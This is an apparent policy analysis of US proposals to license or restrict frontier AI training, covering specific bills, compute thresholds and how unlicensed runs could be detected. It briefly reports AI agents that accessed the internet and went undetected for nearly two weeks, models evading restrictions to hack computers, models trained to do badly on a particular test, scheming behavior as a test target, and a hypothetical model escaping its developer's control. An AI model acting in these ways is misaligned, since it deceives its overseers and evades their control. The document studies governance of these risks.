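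Liability requires no regulatory agency and no forecasts of risk, and Howard prefers to hold the person who misuses a model responsible. Liability works well for ordinary harms but is much weaker for catastrophes, because no company could compensate the victims of a deadly pandemic, and a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway has less reason to pay for extra precautions.

In one hybrid approach, the government would license private oversight bodies instead of developers. *Liability for Misuse of Models* discusses a proposal of this kind by Ball, in which the government would periodically review the bodies' licenses. Ball sees this arrangement as transitional.

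Audits need a standard, and a company's own promises may be a poor one. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers retreated from or found ways around their safety promises within two years. Outsiders also make mistakes, as the incidents involving Irregular showed.

The Cato Institute suggests learning from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the securities industry regulates stockbrokers under federal supervision. Lawfare describes a version in which all frontier developers would have to obey such a body's rules but could appeal to a supervising agency and then to federal court. This would bring in expertise quickly, but it would also give the industry a large role in its own regulation, so the design would have to guard against capture from the start.

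### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are factual. The case for a training license would be stronger if thefts and laboratory accidents proved common, or if release reviewers kept finding harm that had already happened. Companies know much more about such events than the public does, so mandatory reports of incidents and near misses would help settle these disputes.

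Researchers could also test whether anyone can predict a model's dangerous abilities before training it. Developers would file forecasts before several large training runs, and independent testers would compare the forecasts with the finished models. If the forecasts were poor, an agency should not use them to refuse licenses, although it could still require good security. Repeated trials comparing what people can do with a new model and with a search engine or an older model would show how much danger each generation adds.

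The effects on competition are harder to measure in advance. A notification system could record what compliance costs, how long companies wait for a response, and whether new developers keep crossing the threshold. If the gap between closed and open models shrank to a few weeks, controlling only the most advanced US training runs would gain very little time.

Even perfect data would not settle other disagreements, because they are about which risks a legislature should accept. Howard fears the concentration of power more than wide access to powerful models, while supporters of licensing would accept a stronger government and slower progress to reduce a small chance of mass death.

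## Which federal proposals would require permission to train?

Two federal proposals, neither of which is law, would clearly require government permission to train a large AI model. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published one as a model bill in 2024. Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas introduced the other, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026.

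Most of the other bills deal with the release of finished models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let developers start training without approval, but the government could stop them in an emergency.

A proposal requires a license to train if a developer that has filed all its paperwork still may not start training until the agency responds. The table applies this test to the bills and to one unpublished Senate draft.

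| Proposal | Trigger | Regulator | What needs consent | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model bill (2024) | 10^26 operations for "high-concern" models | New agency | Training and release | Civil and criminal | Never introduced |
| S. 5616 (2024) | More than 10^26 operations, plus tests of purpose and access | New Commerce Department office | Nothing in advance, but the office can prohibit a release | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for releasing a prohibited model | Lapsed in January 2025 |
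| S. 2938 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Nothing, but a developer must take part in testing before release | At least $1 million a day | Pending |
| S. 5061 (2026) | Dangerous capabilities | National Security Agency and a new risk board | Nothing, but the developer must give access 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day | Pending |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (2026) | More than 10^26 operations; more duties for richer companies | Commerce Department | Nothing in advance, but the secretary can suspend training, use or release | Up to $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying an emergency order | Pending |
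| Senate draft (September 2026) | The most advanced capabilities | Under negotiation | Nothing known in advance, but the government could block a release | Not public | No published text |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 (2026) | 10^25 operations for the pause and charter; listed traits for the ban | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Training and release, once a pause ends | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies | Pending |

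The pending bills will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

### The 2024 permit bill

The Center for AI Policy's draft Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and sort AI systems into four levels of concern, initially by training compute. A model trained with at least 10^26 operations would count as high-concern, and its developer would need permits to train and deploy it. The developer would have to apply before the training run, and training the model would be illegal if the agency refused.

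The draft also has a fast track for developers of systems that use a lot of computing power but pose little security risk, such as software for self-driving cars, fraud detection or weather forecasting. These developers could apply for an exemption on a short form. Officials could halt dangerous projects in an emergency.

No member of Congress introduced the draft, but it shows that a law requiring permits for training can be written in ordinary statutory language, with a named agency and an explicit prohibition. Under such a law, a court would not have to guess whether Congress meant to give the agency this power, whereas it would if a president relied on the Defense Production Act.

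### Bills that regulate release

Later that year, Sen. Mitt Romney of Utah and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department with power to prohibit releases. It dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would have covered only models that exceeded 10^26 operations, were accessible to users in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for work in one of those fields.

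Some of the bill's duties would have applied during training. Developers would have had to follow federal standards for red-team testing and protecting model weights, and report on how they did so. Owners of large data centers would have had to report their locations. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to identify their foreign customers. The attorney general could have sued to enforce these duties, but no developer would have needed the office's approval to begin a training run.

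The definition of a covered model might have weakened even those duties. An unfinished model usually has no outside users, so a company could have argued that it was not yet "accessible to users in the United States" and therefore not covered. The sponsors evidently meant to cover training, because they defined a developer to include anyone taking steps to start a training run. But the law might never have covered a model that a company kept in-house permanently.

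Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The evaluation would have compared the model with a baseline of what a person could do without access to any covered model. That baseline would have risen as smaller, uncovered models improved, so a large model could have appeared less dangerous each year even if it had not changed.

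After accepting the developer's notice, the office could have opened a review, with 90 days to finish it and five more to announce the result. It could have prohibited the release if it found "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. The developer could then have asked for a second review or appealed to the secretary of commerce, who would have had another 90 days. A company that lost the first review and won its appeal might have waited about six months.

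This was a veto over release and not quite a license. The review was optional, and section 9 prohibited only the deployment of a model that the office had already rejected. The bill itself did not require developers to wait out the 90 days. A company could have published a model's weights the same day it sent its notice, and thousands of people could have downloaded the model before the office prohibited it. The secretary could have closed this gap, because the bill let him set timelines by regulation, but it would have been more careful to put the waiting period in the statute.

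Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing in a 2023 framework. Their September 2025 bill, S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would instead require developers to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that had not complied could not deploy an advanced system, which the bill defines by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

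The tests would look for signs of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them. If a model did badly, the department would send the company a formal report on the risks, but S. 2938 would still allow the release. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation, which helps explain why it would allow this despite its heavy fines.

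The duty to take part could begin during training, because this bill's definition of a developer also includes someone taking steps to start a training run. A company that refused to hand over its data during the run could face the daily fine even if it never released the model. If it cooperated, it could continue training regardless of what the government found.

S. 2938 might lead to a licensing requirement later. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing. The program would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." These would be recommendations, so Congress would have to pass another law to require a license. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the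 Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced.

Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia introduced S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on July 21, 2026. The bill would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights and details of how the models run at least 21 days before putting them on the market. The fine would be at least $100,000 for each day a noncompliant model remains available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also create a public registry, an NSA testbed, incident databases and an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

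Warner's bill would require developers to give the NSA access to their models, similar to the voluntary arrangement in Trump's June executive order. The NSA would have three weeks to study a model and could warn the company or the president about it. According to PolicyRisk, the developer would have to provide access and wait, but would not need approval. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by its performance, or potential performance, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, so a developer might not know that the law applied until it had trained the model.

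A stronger release bill may come from Senate negotiators. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September Reuters report on their draft. The draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

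The negotiators are Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Thune and Cruz matter more than most sponsors because Thune has great influence over what reaches the Senate floor and Cruz over what leaves the committee. When Reuters reported on the draft, the negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. The reported terms would not require permission to train a model. A duty of care could still affect training decisions, since a company that ignored an obvious danger while building a model might have violated that duty before release.

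### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has written the most detailed of the pending bills. He began with a June 2026 discussion draft, which the U.S. House of Representatives posted as *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Its first title deals with frontier AI and would formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, within the Commerce Department. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* also lists definitions for frontier developers, safety frameworks and "independent verification organizations", which assess developers from outside. Obernolte reused many of these terms in the FRONTIER Act in July, so the June draft is best read as an earlier attempt at the same kind of regulation.

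One sentence in section 4(k) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reads very much like a licensing requirement. A large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. This would apply to a developer that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

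The short statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the company must renew it every year. It would not have to describe its planned training runs or show that its models are safe. The Commerce Department would publish a list of the companies that had filed, and the bill gives the department no grounds for rejecting a truthful and complete statement. Section 4(k) therefore requires registration, not a license. The penalty for developing a model without registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is less than half a percent of the $1 billion in spending that brings a company under the rule.

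The bill's other duties resemble those in California's SB 53, with some additions. Large developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, but Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks instead of leaving their content mostly to the companies. A third party would audit compliance every year. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and unauthorized access to a model's weights would count as one even if nobody was hurt.

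Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need continuous assessment by an independent verification organization licensed by Commerce. At least every six months, the organization would report on whether the company's precautions were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it would respond to any recommended corrections, and the organization would have seven days to give an opinion on the response.

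An unfavorable opinion from the assessor would not by itself stop a training run. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the assessor's power would depend partly on those rules. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

Section 8 would let the secretary suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that presents such a risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, the risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could be further away. The secretary could use that reading to act early in a model's development. A company would reply that "imminent" adds nothing unless the harm itself must be close.

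Suppose a company is 60 days into its 69-day run of 1.2×10^26 operations when the secretary concludes that the model may escape the company's control. The secretary could stop the run that day with a provisional order, but would first have to give the company a chance to respond unless the danger was too urgent. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the request. Without a final order, the provisional order would expire by day 105. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding each time.

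The order would also cover altered versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. This would prevent the company from avoiding a suspension by training a new model to imitate the old one. A violation would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring 10 years in prison.

The FRONTIER Act may have the same gap as SB 53 in the early weeks of training, because it also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough computing power. Until about day 58, the company in the example could argue that it did not yet have a frontier model for the secretary to suspend. The better reading is probably that developing a frontier model includes training it, since the power to suspend would otherwise do little during a first training run. Congress could remove the doubt by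 covering any model the developer intends to train past the threshold.

Section 8 would also limit the president. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under this section, and an order issued for that reason under another law would be unenforceable. A company that received a letter like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June could sue to have it set aside on this ground. The department might answer that it acted for a different reason, to keep technology away from foreign military-intelligence agencies, and a court would have to decide whether that was true. The bill would also override many state rules on the safety of frontier models.

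Unlike a license, which requires the developer to justify each run, this bill would require the government to justify each suspension. That is a major difference for a company with an uneventful run, because it would never need to ask for permission. The difference matters less for a model that worries officials, because the secretary could stop the run before finishing the technical assessment.

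### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards could not keep up, and argued that they had taken no meaningful steps to honor those promises. It also cited an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. According to the office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

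The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of other advanced models, and then require companies to get a charter.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the introduced text of the ban covers two kinds of superintelligence: systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks or in most fields, and systems that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), was broader, covering systems that merely matched people "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that someone could easily modify to do so. No charter could permit a superintelligent system.

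The pause would immediately stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 used in most US laws and bills, and some models released in 2023 may have passed it. The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Until then, companies would have nowhere to apply for permission, so the pause would effectively ban every training run it covered.

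The pause in Stan's account has no fixed end date and could last a long time. The president would have to nominate a secretary, the Senate would have to confirm the nominee, and Congress would have to fund the department. The department would then have to hire scarce experts and write rules for a technology that changes every few months. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed most of its agencies within about four months of the 2002 law that created it, but those agencies already had employees and rules. An administration that opposed AI development could prolong the pause by leaving jobs vacant, while one that favored development could rush out weak rules.

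After the pause, according to Stan, only companies with a charter from the department could build or sell advanced AI. The charter is a training license under the test used here, because a company without one could not lawfully build an advanced model even if it never intended to release it. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. The two requirements are compatible if a company needs a charter to work on advanced models and then a separate approval for each release.

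A chartered company might be able to start new runs under general supervision, without applying for a permit each time. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes supervision in which companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. The secretary could also change the definition of "advanced" as technology progressed. That power would make it easier to keep the law up to date, but it would also let one official decide how many companies needed a charter.

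The House bill in Wilkins's November report is H.R. 10538, the House version of the September bill. It drew new attention after the midterm elections because Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress.

Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and employees could be banned from the industry for 10 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as being forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The charter would therefore carry much harsher penalties than the FRONTIER Act's registration, where the daily penalty for not filing is less than many of these companies spend on computing in an hour.

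### Would the bill ban models already in use?

The ban on "superintelligence precursor" traits may be more important than the charter. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November, quotes a definition covering any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays one of them, whether it is deployed inside a company or to the public.

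The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Schlangen argues that current models already have it. The sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. They also said these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

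Schlangen is right, given the wording he quotes. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but "automate" has no such qualifier, and a company could violate the provision simply by keeping its current model on its servers. The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowing of a substantial risk and ignoring it, so an executive who had read a test report suggesting that a model had one of the traits would risk criminal penalties.

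A supporter could answer that the bill is meant to cover current models. The sponsors wrote it because they think companies have already built systems they cannot control. According to their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests a company might be able to alter a model and keep it. But nobody knows how to remove a model's ability to help with AI research without also removing its general ability to write code and analyze data. If possession were illegal from the first day, the company would also need an exemption to keep the model while it tried to alter it.

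The precursor ban also makes the charter's purpose unclear. A model trained with far more than 10^25 operations is likely to be good at programming, which speeds up AI research. If most large general-purpose models had a prohibited trait, a company could obtain a charter and still have no lawful way to train one. The department could license weaker models and specialized ones, such as those for weather or protein structures, but the bill would in effect ban what people usually call frontier models.

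The sponsors could fix much of this without giving up the ban. They could define how much acceleration is too much, name a test for measuring it, and give existing models a grace period. They could also let chartered companies study models with precursor traits in secure facilities, since researchers need access to some of these models to learn how to control them.

Casar has since suggested a narrower bill. According to Schlangen, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A skinny bill would therefore need its own definition. It might not include a license. Congress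 could ban the method without restricting other training runs, or it could let an agency approve some uses of the method.

### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed government control over training, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he outlined a law that would require leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

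A power to block training could take several forms, and Amodei's outline does not specify which one a statute should use. If a company had to wait for the government's decision before every large run, the law would create a license. If the company could start unless officials objected, the law would create a veto, like the one S. 5616 would have created for release. If officials could act only after finding a serious danger, the power would resemble the FRONTIER Act's emergency order.

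The waiting period would regulate how a developer uses a new model internally, which most of the bills do not. During those 60 to 90 days, the developer would already have trained the model and might be selling it to customers, but could not yet use it to speed up its own research. This addresses recursive self-improvement much more precisely than a ban on possessing any model capable of it. The rule would be hard to enforce, though, because engineers use AI for programming all day, and someone, presumably the evaluators inside the company, would have to work out which of that programming was helping to build the next model.

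Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic is a leading company, but the waiting period would hurt the leaders most, because they have much stronger models to use. A better test of the plan is whether its duties would apply only to companies at the frontier, and whether officials who could block training would have to follow published standards.

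### The new Congress

Sponsors who want to continue after January 3 will have to reintroduce their bills under new numbers and start over in committee. S. 5616 already lapsed at the end of the previous Congress, two weeks after its introduction, and Romney had retired from the Senate by then.

The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti, although several employees of AI companies supported it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Its chances should improve somewhat in January. Rep. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to top the Democratic agenda "on day one". However, Wilkins notes that it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will support the bill.

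Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI, and he can veto anything the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, so a training license would need many Republican votes unless Trump changed his mind. The Senate negotiators' draft has a better chance because two of its three authors are Republicans, but it would regulate the release of models rather than their training.

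## Which training runs and which companies would be covered?

Training compute is the most practical trigger for a licensing requirement. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, and an outsider can check it without seeing the model. But compute is only a rough measure of danger, and it is becoming less reliable. A careful statute would use it to decide who must apply, not who gets a license, and would add a second test for capable models below the compute threshold.

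### The case for compute

A requirement to get a license before training must depend on something developers can determine before the model exists, such as training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that companies plan large training runs carefully because a run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. A developer that knows the planned size of its model and the amount of training data can calculate the compute in advance, and so can tell during planning whether it needs a license.

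A compute threshold is also hard to evade because, with a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute usually gets a weaker model. A cloud provider can measure how much compute a customer uses without learning what data or design the customer chose. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts most universities and small companies.

Heim and Koessler treat training compute as an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors, which tends to increase its abilities and, in turn, its risk, but each link is only approximate. They would therefore use a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that triggers notification, testing and perhaps some precautions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

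This argument supports requiring a license application above a threshold, but it doesn't support refusing a license because a run is large. It also suggests that the license threshold should be higher than the notification threshold, since Heim and Koessler think stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. Congress could, for example, require notice at 10^26 operations and a license at 10^27.

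### What a compute threshold misses

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that no government has justified choosing 10^26 operations over a smaller or larger number. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* partly answers this objection by pointing out that the most capable models of the time had used at most about 5×10^25 operations, so nobody knew what a model trained with 10^26 could do. That was a reasonable basis for the threshold in 2023, but it no longer applies because several companies have since trained models above that level.

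Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that pace, three years after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with about 6×10^24, a sixteenth as many.

Hooker's evidence includes a public leaderboard on which the best score by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Hooker also notes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons somewhat overstate the case against compute thresholds, because a small model trained on a lot of data can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading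 language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. If so, a threshold still covers the models in which new dangers first appear, but it will miss later models that match them with less compute.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can speed up that process. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that a smaller "student" model can be nearly as capable as its "teacher" while staying under the threshold. If one company trains both models, it will already have needed a license for the teacher. The gap is larger when a company distills someone else's model.

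Reinforcement learning has also weakened the link between compute and ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained this way to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and math, though it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler doubt that improvements after pre-training will let a model skip several generations of scaling, and they note that some of these methods work better on larger models.

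Models like o1 also get better with more computing power for each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. Counting that computing toward the threshold would be awkward, because a model's legal status would then depend on how somebody used it. The effect has limits, since a model of GPT-4's ability might make little use of 100,000 times as much computing per question. A training license cannot do much about this directly, but the agency could require developers to test their models with generous amounts of computing per answer.

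Modifications that take little compute are harder to control. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. Someone could therefore use fewer than 10^24 operations to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model trained with 10^26. A threshold low enough to cover that work would also cover many harmless projects.

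Lower thresholds for particular subjects have their own loopholes. Biden's executive order set a lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, but Hooker observes that a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. One biological model exceeded the threshold about sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models.

### How many models are above 10^26?

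A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP would grow from about 10 at the start of 2026 to about 30 by the start of 2027, with conservative and aggressive scenarios of about 10 and 80 for 2027. Its middle projection for 2030 was 235 models, with alternatives of 61 and 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028.

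An agency licensing each run would have received about 20 applications in 2026 and would average nearly 70 a year from 2027 through 2029, according to Epoch AI's middle projection. It might receive more, because Epoch AI counts a model and later versions built on it as one model and leaves out models that companies never disclose. The agency would have to raise the threshold, hire many more experts, or license companies instead of individual runs.

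### Would another trigger work better?

A legislature could replace compute with one of four other tests, or combine them.

| Trigger | Can a developer apply it before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the planned model size and data | Misses capable models trained with little compute |
| Training cost | Roughly, depending on chip prices and efficiency | Covers fewer large runs as computing gets cheaper |
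| Company revenue or research spending | Yes, from its accounts | Identifies the company but not the run |
| Measured capability | No, since there is no model to measure | Gives developers a reason not to test |
| Agency list | Only if the list describes the planned model | The agency has to understand a model before listing it |

Cost is an imprecise test because estimates for the same training run can differ. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26-operation run would cost about $70 million, assuming that chips rent for $1.80 an hour. At the same rent, chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilization would need about 69 million chip-hours, costing $125 million. The run would have met the $100 million test in California's SB 1047 only under the second estimate.

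Heim and Koessler also cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. If $100 million buys 8×10^25 operations today, it would buy about 3.2×10^26 in a little over four years. A $100 million cost test would then exempt runs three times the size of those that worried legislators in 2023.

Revenue is easier to verify, but it measures commercial success. California's SB 53 sets the line at $500 million in revenue, up from the $100 million the bill's author originally set, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A startup with $10 billion from investors and few customers would fall below that line. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of $1 billion in research spending would cover that startup. They argue that it would also need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly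 than their models. Spending works well for deciding which companies to supervise, but it does not identify which of a company's many training runs need permission.

Capability is closest to what a regulator cares about. The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that this test was meant to keep the law current as algorithms improved. But developers and officials can disagree about which benchmarks to use, and a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would discourage companies from looking for them.

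An agency could instead keep a list of the kinds of models it already understands and exempt them from licensing. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a similar inventory of chemicals made in the United States, and a manufacturer needs clearance to make one that is not on it. Deciding whether two models are the same kind would be harder than it is for chemicals, which have fixed structures, because models with the same design can have very different abilities if they learned from different data.

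The best rule would probably combine a compute threshold with a capability trigger. A developer below the threshold would have to pause training and apply for a license if it found a specified dangerous ability. To keep this from discouraging tests, the statute would have to require a minimum set of them for runs somewhat below the threshold.

### How could a regulator find an unlicensed run?

A license requirement is of little use if a company can train in secret. Biden's order would have required reports on data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second, and S. 5616, the 2024 U.S. Senate bill, used the same figure. At 40 percent utilization, such a data center would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 29 days:

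- 10^20 × 0.40 = 4×10^19 operations per second
- 4×10^19 × 86,400 seconds = about 3.46×10^24 operations per day
- 10^26 ÷ (3.46×10^24) = about 28.9 days

The run would take about 39 days at 30 percent utilization and about 23 days at 50 percent. A regulator that received monthly usage reports might learn of a run only after it had finished. To give earlier notice, providers would have to report when a customer reserved the chips rather than when they billed the customer.

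Cloud companies already have much of the necessary information, because they charge customers by the chip-hour. If each chip peaks at 10^15 operations per second, 10^26 operations would take at least about 28 million chip-hours. A customer that rents fewer cannot have trained a covered model on those chips alone. The agency could therefore use chip-hours as a simple screening rule, without anyone inspecting the customer's code. The rule would have to use the chip's peak speed in its fastest number format, because chips do less precise arithmetic faster.

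A customer that uses more than 28 million chip-hours may be running a model rather than training one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that answering users' questions with a popular model can eventually take far more computing than training it did. The provider would have to ask what the chips were used for, and the agency might need the developer's training logs to check the answer.

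Companies can also split a run across data centers. Ten data centers, each with a tenth of the capacity, could finish in about the same 29 days if the connections between them were fast enough. The run would still exceed 10^26 operations and need a license, but none of the data centers would reach the reporting threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that SB 1047's identity checks also depended on a compute threshold. A customer could have avoided them by dividing its orders among providers. An agency could reduce this problem by setting the reporting level at, say, a tenth of the license threshold and adding up orders from related companies.

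None of this reveals much about a company that owns its data centers. To monitor such a company, the agency would need reports from the company, inspections, and records of chip sales. Officials could use the sales records to decide which companies to question, since 100,000 of these chips are enough to finish the run in a month. Some researchers have also proposed chips that can verify claims about how they are used. Hooker warns that tracing a run may be infeasible when many participants each contribute some of the hardware.

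### What counts as a run?

The statute would have to specify when a run begins. S. 5616 included anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", which might cover a company that had only ordered chips. Because the offense could carry prison time, the statute should use a clearer starting point, such as when a developer first adjusts the parameters of a model it plans to train past the threshold. The law should also prohibit anyone from crossing the threshold without a license, whatever they originally planned. A company that wanted to extend a run from 9×10^25 to 1.1×10^26 operations would then have to stop and apply for a license.

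The practical argument for counting only pre-training is strong. Heim and Koessler favor this approach because developers fine-tune the same model many times, often after another company has trained it. They also argued that fine-tuning added little to the total, usually around 1 percent of pre-training compute. That second reason is weaker now. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were reporting industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20 percent of the whole training budget, and many observers expected the share to rise.

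If a model's total includes computation by previous owners, a student who makes a tiny change to an open-weight model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations has produced a model above the threshold. SB 1047 addressed this by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, at 3×10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million. A licensing law could likewise count all of a developer's own work on a model but apply a separate threshold to modifications by others.

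The statute also needs a rule for failed runs. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a copy saved two days earlier, the statute could exclude the two days of lost work, provided the developer's records show which copy it used. This would be consistent with the Frontier Model Forum's advice on discarded versions. An experiment with disappointing results should still count if it stayed in the model, because otherwise a company could exclude part of any run by calling it a failure.

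Synthetic data, which one model produces for training another, is a harder case. The European Union's AI Act suggests counting the compute used to generate it. That closes part of the distillation loophole, but if a developer uses the same data for five models, the statute would have to specify whether to count that compute once or five times. Models that keep learning after release would be harder still. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that counting all the compute these models use would make the threshold cover almost anything in wide use. The original license could instead set a limit on later learning and require a new application to exceed it.

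### One run under two definitions

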